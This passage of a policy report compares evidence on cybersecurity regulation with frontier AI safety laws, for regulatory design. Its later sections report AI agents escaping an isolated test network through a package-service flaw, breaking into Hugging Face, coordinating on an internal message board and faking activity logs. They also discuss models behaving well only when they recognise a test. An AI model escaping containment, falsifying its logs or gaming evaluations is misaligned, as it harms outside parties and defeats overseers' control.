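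The second conclusion goes further than the evidence because the review selected studies of controls, not of laws that require them. A law can also specify how an organisation must run a control, such as by setting patch deadlines. Federal agencies seem to have fixed vulnerabilities faster under CISA's deadlines.

Woods and Seymour are more careful about cause and effect, because few of the studies could test whether a control caused the better outcome and none was a randomised trial. Criminals target financial firms, so these firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls, and a simple comparison could make good controls look useless. Researchers also tend to study what they can scan from the internet, so there is less evidence on internal controls. Companies that sell security products have little reason to publish studies showing their products fail. But the top two measures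 are mostly routine maintenance, which is hard to sell, so commercial bias probably does not explain their ranking.

Other rankings of controls give different results. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from a research centre at Indiana University, lists 12 top safeguards for local governments. Three are forms of multi-factor authentication, and the list omits patching. CACR scored each safeguard by how many of three published sources supported it, while Woods and Seymour looked for links with incidents and losses. Both lists include secure settings and control of administrator accounts. Legislators who want to require the most effective controls therefore have good support for those two, but less for an exact order.

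### Hospitals that buy security technology

US hospitals are useful for studying security rules because federal law requires them to have basic security and a commercial database records the technologies they use. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) matched more than 5,000 hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It measured each hospital's investment by counting its security technologies, up to ten.

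The researchers wanted to separate "substantive" adopters, which build technology into their daily work, from "symbolic" adopters, which have it mainly for appearance. A symbolic adopter might install a system without connecting it to others or training anyone to use it, which is close to box-ticking. No database records this, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time, and interpreted one group as symbolic. Older, smaller, for-profit and faith-based hospitals were more likely to be in that group. Teaching hospitals were less likely to be in it, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

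In the symbolic group, hospitals with more security technology had a growing risk of a breach, while in the substantive group technology made no significant difference to the trend. Across both groups, hospitals with more technology had more breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers. Better-equipped hospitals may also discover more of their breaches. The paper cites an estimate that only one in ten breaches is discovered.

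The study is weak evidence against box-ticking. The researchers never observed how hospitals used their technology, and they inferred the groups from the same breaches that the groups were supposed to explain. A hospital whose breaches increased for some other reason could have been placed in the symbolic group. That group also seems to have been small. In the model, its yearly risk of a breach was about 38 percentage points above the other group's by 2013. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so no more than about one hospital in 20 could have faced a risk that high.

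### Voluntary and required investment

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that hospitals investing in security before a breach had fewer failures, while investment in response to a breach showed no clear benefit. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's summary, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (2013).

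Early investment seemed to achieve less when hospitals were under legal pressure to invest. In a version of the analysis that valued the controls in dollars, each extra unit of early investment lowered the rate of breaches by 4% without such pressure, but by only about 1% with it. This difference is uncertain, since its estimate is only 1.9 times its standard error. Hospitals that have to invest may buy what the law mentions instead of what they need.

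The same analysis also contains evidence in favour of the law. For a hospital with no security investment, legal pressure was associated with a 79% lower breach rate. The difference shrank as investment rose, possibly because the law brought weak hospitals up to a basic level, leaving less for extra spending to improve. Hospitals under legal pressure may also have differed in other ways that affected their breach rates.

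The two studies disagree about whether more security technology goes with fewer breaches, although they used the same main databases. This may be partly because they counted breaches differently. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with at least one breach, while Angst and colleagues identified 515, because they counted a breach at a hospital chain against every hospital in the chain. Their yearly total jumped from 9 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, probably because of breaches at a few large chains. With so few breaches, the counting method could change whether security spending appears to help.

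An earlier study of 243 hospitals, Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), found that compliance improved security at hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference at mature ones. This is plausible, because a basic requirement adds little at a hospital that already exceeds it. However, the study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception, and the National Audit Office found that the least mature UK departments were especially likely to overrate themselves.

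### Attestation in the health-records programme

The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, they had to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of the records, which included protecting patients' data. The same two researchers later matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed.

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
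|---|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, by insiders | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, by insiders | No link | No link |

This design is better than comparing all hospitals at a single point in time, because it accounts for lasting differences between them. But a hospital might attest just when new managers are improving its security, and matching cannot rule that out.

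*How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?* (2019) examined hospitals' efforts to reach meaningful use, whether or not they had attested to reaching it. It found no significant effect on the total number of breaches, but the risk of accidental breaches was 1.8 times as high. Introducing electronic records tripled the risk of a breach. The programme therefore promoted both security and a new source of risk, so an evaluator who compared breach counts before and after it could blame the security requirements for harm that came from the records. Because accidental breaches rose early, a one-year study could also have reached the wrong conclusion.

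### Breach notification laws and identity theft

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had passed breach notification laws. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

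To illustrate the comparison, suppose identity theft rises by 20% in states without a law. In a state that passes one, it rises from 80 to 90 cases per 100,000 people. If that state had followed the others, it would have reached 96, so the law appears to have prevented about 6% of the expected cases. This method removes national trends and permanent differences between states, but not the effect of another change in the same state at the same time, such as a new police unit for fraud.

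Romanosky and colleagues used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They avoided counts of reported breaches because breach notification laws would themselves raise those counts. The laws affect victims' complaints much less, though a notification letter might prompt some people to check their accounts and complain, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

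An early version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. A later manuscript reported 5.7%. A small benefit is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The comparison may also miss part of the benefit. A customer's home state determines which law applies, so an Oregon retailer must notify its Californian customers under California's law. If the retailer improves its security to avoid having to notify them, identity theft falls in states without a law as well as in states with one. The average also combines laws that work differently. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes an article that separates them by who must be told, who can enforce the law and how likely harm must be before a firm has to notify anyone.

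### Do customers punish a breached firm?

Notification laws could work in two ways. People who learn of a leak can protect themselves, for example by blocking new credit in their name. Firms may also improve their security because they fear losing customers.

In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether that fear is justified. In September 2014 a journalist revealed a breach at the US retailer Home Depot, in which thieves took 56 million card numbers. The researchers followed debit card sales at 302 of its stores for 20 weeks. Of these, 188 were within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, so customers could easily switch. If customers punished Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at those stores than at the other 114.

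Hydari and colleagues found no such difference and concluded that notification laws may be ineffective. But their estimate for sales is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%, and even a 5% fall would worry a retailer. Their estimate for store visits is more precise, ranging from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 7%. The paper also cites a study of another retailer whose customers temporarily spent less after a breach.

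Even if no customer left Home Depot, notification laws could reduce identity theft by helping people protect themselves. They could also influence firms, because notifying customers costs money and firms risk being sued. The study therefore casts doubt on one way the laws might work, not on the 6.1% estimate.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% claim

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme requires specific controls, an approach that Woods and Seymour doubt. The five controls are firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. Firms need a certificate to win certain government contracts.

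Woods and Seymour describe a study that tested the scheme on paper. Researchers invented four firms with different networks and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of 10,000 real ones. They found that 137 of the 200 could affect the firms, and that the five controls at least partly mitigated all but two of those (98.5%).

The share of attacks that the controls stop could be lower than 98.5%. The study assumed that firms install patches on time, but many don't. It also gave every vulnerability equal weight, but attackers exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities. At that rate, about seven of the 137 would be exploited. If the two that the controls missed were among those seven, the controls would have dealt with five out of seven, or 71%. The study did not cover attacks that need no software flaw, such as a phone call asking for a password.

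The UK government also says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Insurance claims reflect real losses, but these organisations chose to join the scheme or wanted contracts that required it, so they may already have been more careful than their competitors. The table shows how much of the 92% difference the scheme could explain, depending on how many fewer claims its members would have made without it.

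| Fewer claims members would have made without the scheme | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 92% | None |

If selection explained the whole difference, members would be less than one-twelfth as likely as the comparison firms to make a claim even without the scheme. That seems extreme, so the controls probably help. But firm size could also affect the comparison. The broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of claims, so the scheme would look more effective than it is if its members were smaller than the comparison firms.

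Selection also means that a compulsory scheme may not have the same result. Suppose the scheme reduces claims by 60% among careful firms, which install updates within days because they want to be secure. A reluctant firm that updates its computers only in the week before certification would get much less from the same certificate. But it may have started with weaker security, and Kwon and Johnson's study of 243 hospitals suggests that such organisations have the most to gain.

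### Comparisons that could settle the question

The notification study comes closest to isolating the effect of a rule, because it used differences in timing and an outcome that victims reported. A government could create similar conditions by introducing a requirement in some regions or sectors a year before others. It would need to choose the order at random, since officials might otherwise start with the best-prepared firms. It would also need loss data that do not depend on the new rule, such as insurance claims.

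If the UK government requires Cyber Essentials for contracts above a certain value, researchers could also compare suppliers whose contracts fall just above the limit with those whose contracts fall just below it. These firms should be alike in most ways except that one group had to get the certificate. The comparison would show what the scheme does for firms that join because they must, which legislators need to know when considering a wider mandate. However, suppliers could distort the comparison by splitting contracts to stay below the limit.

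The government could also offer free certification to a random selection of small firms and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Comparing only the firms that accepted would bring back the selection problem. Because many firms would ignore the offer, the trial would have to be very large. If the offer raised the share of certified firms from 10% to 50%, and certification halved a 2% yearly risk, each group would need about 16,000 firms.

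## AI safety obligations compared with the cybersecurity regimes

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so legislators cannot try out safety rules on thousands of firms. New AI safety laws rely mainly on safety frameworks, which are published documents in which a developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Leading developers first published these frameworks voluntarily, and governments have begun to make them compulsory.

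### What the laws require

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) on models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Office can also apply these duties to smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, lists four duties: developers must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. The Act gives few details, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies them. Developers that don't sign the Code must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

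California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which California defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also send summaries to the state describing the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature.

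Illinois passed a stricter law in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table applies the same six questions to these laws as to the cybersecurity regimes.

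| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| What does it measure? | Tests, risk assessments, safeguards and security | Whether developers publish a framework, follow it and report honestly | Much the same as California | The same, plus internal controls for compliance |
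| Who checks? | AI Office; under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | State officials | State officials | An auditor hired by the developer, and state officials |
| How often? | For each model, with updates | For each new model; yearly framework review | Much the same as California | The same, plus a yearly audit |
| What does failure cost? | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
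| How fast do requirements change? | Officials can designate models and update the Code | Developers can revise their own frameworks | Developers can revise their own frameworks | Developers can revise their own frameworks |
| Do results feed back? | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Incident reports in 15 days; state summaries from 2027 | Incident reports in 72 hours | Incident reports in 72 hours; published audits |

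The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. If a month of extra safety testing would cost this developer $50 million in lost sales, the developer would save money by skipping the tests even if it were certain to pay California's fine. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the $1 million limit applies to each violation, but the state would have to prove 50 violations to match the cost of the delay.

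The United States has no comparable federal law. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A second order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. Neither order replaces the state laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would replace much of this state legislation, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

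### Rules that developers write for themselves

Under the state laws, as under FISMA, officials mostly see documents. But FISMA gave agencies a catalogue of controls written by NIST. SB 53 does not prescribe any particular standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply by setting lenient thresholds and following its own framework exactly.

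Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. Suppose one promises to stop any test in which a model reaches the internet, and another promises "appropriate containment". If models reach the internet at both companies and both let the tests continue, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The False Claims Act has a similar weakness, since it punishes a defence contractor for reporting a false security score but not for honestly reporting a very low one.

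There is still a reasonable case for starting with compulsory transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends it on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This approach also fits Coglianese and Lazer's case for process-based rules, and SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans as well as write them.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Legislators risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure helps only if it gives officials information they can use, and the report says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

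Publication lets outsiders compare what a developer promised with what it did, which FISMA's internal files do not allow. A watchdog group tried this within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under its own framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

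OpenAI denied any breach. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. Critics replied that the wording was clear, and that if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have changed it before the release. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

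PCI DSS assessors also interpret unclear rules, but the PCI Council writes those rules and can correct them for everyone. In this case the developer wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. Officials could reduce such disputes by requiring each framework to name the test that triggers each safeguard, and by applying the stricter reading of an unclear rule until the developer publishes a correction.

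### A break-in that California's law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* retells OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It confined them to an isolated network whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software.

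The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test OpenAI was running.

Mission Local reports that about 1,200 AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step supervision, found a message board that agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Yet a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

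The law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer, except in evaluations designed to provoke deception. That exception is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to report every such test that succeeded. But OpenAI was testing hacking, and the test harmed a company that had no part in it. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to cover such a case, although its application to a developer's internal tests may be disputed.

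California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no equivalent rule requires AI developers to disclose containment failures, according to KQED. Anthropic and Meta have since described other cases in which their systems got into outside organisations without permission, and SB 53 did not cover those either. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports that the state does receive are exempt from public records requests, and companies can remove trade secrets from them.

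Officials have responded outside the reporting system. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm its test environment was isolated. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held a hearing on the hack, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator now want a law to slow AI development and better manage its risks.

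### Who should check the developers?

Legislators have repeatedly proposed compulsory outside checks and then dropped them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly audits. The first version of RAISE required outside evaluators, and legislators added a similar rule to SB 53 in July 2025. CSIS found that they removed both requirements amid industry opposition. Companies objected to a similar rule in the EU Code, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already judged safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified experts.

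The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, where each higher tier includes all the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report incidents |
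| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework that meets federal minimums; yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification body |

The verification body could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. The developer could challenge the order. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for most other breaches.

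The bill also defines a critical incident more broadly, including loss of control even if no one is injured. This definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The verification body would judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% expects a loss of $25 billion and passes the developer, while one who puts it at 2% expects a loss of $100 billion and fails it. Assessors under the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework may disagree too, but AI assessors would have to agree on a probability that nobody can measure.

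The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a market of licensed verifiers would attract the best experts and give each firm a track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, under which governments would set goals and licensed private regulators would compete to achieve them. In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted further improvements.

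A verifier's track record on catastrophes would be of little use in judging it, since a lax verifier and a strict one would probably both have clean records. Track records would be more informative if the government also checked verifiers' work on questions that come up often, such as whether a test network is really isolated.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the official who would write the rules and license the verifiers. FISMA's history suggests that this gap is serious, because OPM's inspector general reported failures for years while no official had to act on them.

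OpenAI proposed in June that Congress write the state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen the government's AI testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate bill that senators have negotiated over. It would override state laws, require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. The main dispute in September was over who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

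*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes outside audits of AI developers in which auditors would have secure access to confidential information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception. These levels would show the public how thoroughly the auditor had checked, which would prevent a common confusion over PCI DSS certificates.

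### Lessons that carry over from cybersecurity

Auditors' conflict of interest could be worse in AI than in cybersecurity. Trustwave did thousands of audits, so it could survive the loss of any one client. A verification body with two very large developers as clients might lose half its income by failing one of them. Illinois lets the developer hire its own auditor, and the FRONTIER Act leaves conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations.

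The reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, such as random assignment and pay from a common fund, would be easy to organise for so few companies. Illinois's emergency agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law, which is part of what these reforms would need. But the agency would have to choose auditors from a small group of experts who move between developers, government and research. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

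The OpenAI investigation shows that the choice of scope matters as much in AI as it does under PCI DSS. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident. According to Mission Local, they could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report revealed much about what the agents did, but could not show whether the company had ignored warnings. An auditor required by law would need the power to choose the dates and the questions.

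Evidence also becomes outdated quickly. A yearly audit in Illinois could describe a model that the developer has since replaced, just as accreditation files described computers that had changed many times. Developers can run some checks much more often. Before each dangerous test, a developer could run a script that tries to reach the internet from inside the test network and stops the test if it succeeds. An auditor could rerun the script without warning. A simple script might have missed the route that OpenAI's agents took, because they used an unknown flaw. But a team paid to break out of the network, like the testers that PCI DSS requires for segmented networks, might have found it.

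PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside AI companies. Their presence would address stale evidence more directly than yearly visits. But like the US meat inspectors, the auditors could lack the expertise to judge a safety plan even if they were on site every day.

Incident data are as important for AI safety as for cybersecurity, and the AI laws have copied some of the same reporting requirements. CSIS notes that the 72-hour reporting deadline resembles those for data breaches and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. AI developers may also keep investigation reports vague for fear of lawsuits, as breached firms do, so Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal to offer confidentiality in exchange for disclosure would suit AI incidents too.

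Requirements for AI also need fast revision, but it matters who revises them. CISA both issues its directives and updates the catalogue. The state laws let developers revise their own frameworks, including by loosening them. KQED cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Illinois requires developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of any major change. This lets critics object, but a regulator could also require approval before a developer weakens a safeguard.

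### Where the comparison breaks down

Cybersecurity researchers know roughly which controls are associated with fewer losses, because thousands of firms suffer attacks and insurers record the claims. AI developers have no comparable list of controls. CSIS found that nearly every law and voluntary scheme it examined calls for a framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce risk. It attributes this agreement largely to the same companies and experts having helped shape them, so the agreement is weak evidence that the measures work.

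Some of the evidence from cybersecurity applies to AI safety, because part of AI safety is ordinary computer security. Developers need to lock down settings, control administrator accounts and divide their networks to stop thieves from stealing a model. The same measures can slow down a model that tries to escape. They do not help determine whether a model with no internet access would help a user build a biological weapon.

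Catastrophes on the scale the laws define are too rare to measure. If five developers each had a yearly risk *p* of causing one, the chance that none occurred in three years would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵. Even with a risk of 18% a year, that chance is about 5%, so three years without a catastrophe cannot rule out a very high risk. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, although each new model may change it.

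A government also could not compare regulated developers with unregulated ones. Detecting a fall in risk from 2% to 1% requires observing about 4,600 firms for a year, and five developers would take 920 years to provide as many observations. But officials can know five companies very well. Putting ten inspectors at each would take only 50 people, while the Pentagon expected 92 assessment firms to cover about 70,000 contractors. An AI regulator therefore has to rely on close inspection, tests and near misses, because it is unlikely to get statistical proof that its rules reduce catastrophes.

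Some failures may also be impossible to undo. Heartland could pay for its breach and banks could issue new cards, but a developer cannot cancel stolen copies of its model. The National Academies' warning about relying on penalties after the fact therefore supports giving officials powers to act before release. Officials may hesitate to use those powers, as OPM's managers did when their inspector general suggested shutting down unauthorised systems. The FRONTIER Act would make action somewhat easier by allowing officials to restrict a model rather than suspend it.

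An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Firewalls do not do this, though Volkswagen's cars did something similar in emissions tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, and a developer with a limit of 3% would release the model. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error around 2% without bringing the estimate closer to 10%. Banks can hide a CBEST exercise from their own security staff, but hiding a test from a model is harder because any detail of the scenario may reveal that it is a test.

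### What a catalogue of known AI failures could contain

Agencies must fix the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, which attackers have already used. An AI counterpart could list observed failures, each with a fix and a deadline. Regulators would not have to agree on every possible risk first, and they could learn from incidents too small to count as catastrophes.

One entry could cover escapes from test networks. The day before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI described another unreleased model that had escaped from an isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to KQED. In both cases, the only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. Any developer whose test network has such a link now has good reason to check it.

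The problem extends beyond OpenAI. KQED also describes an April test of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. A researcher challenged the model to escape from a closed-off system and send a message. It succeeded, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

A second entry could cover the activity logs that OpenAI's agents faked. Other developers can learn from that failure not to rely on records their agents can alter. The table sketches how the two entries might look for the Hugging Face incident, with fixes based on what went wrong.

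| | Escape from the test network | Faked activity logs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure | Agents reached the internet and broke into another company | Agents faked parts of the record of what they had done |
| Conditions | Cyber safeguards off, flaw in the service linking the test network to the outside | Agents able to alter their own logs |
| Possible fix | Repair the flaw and remove the outside link during hacking tests | Keep a second record on a machine that the agents cannot reach |
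| How to check it | Testers try to break out of the network | Testers try to change the second record from inside the network |
| Possible deadline | Before the next test of this kind | Before the next test of this kind |

A regulator could check these fixes at every developer and at the government's own testing bodies. Each fix, like those in CISA's catalogue, is a single task that officials can confirm is finished.

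Other entries would be harder to write. CISA lists a vulnerability only if there is a clear remedy, and the same patch works on every copy of the software. No known fix reliably stops a model from deceiving people, and training that helps one model may not help the next. For such failures, the catalogue could require extra monitoring or human approval for certain actions, and label the underlying problem as unsolved. Without that label, developers might treat meeting the requirements as proof that the model itself was safe.

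The catalogue would also need more reports than SB 53 now produces. The law would have to cover escapes and near misses during tests, and let officials publish failures even if they kept the developer's trade secrets confidential. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a full description of a test could help later models recognise it. Officials could publish the failure and the fix, but give the exact test only to developers and auditors, who would keep it out of training data.
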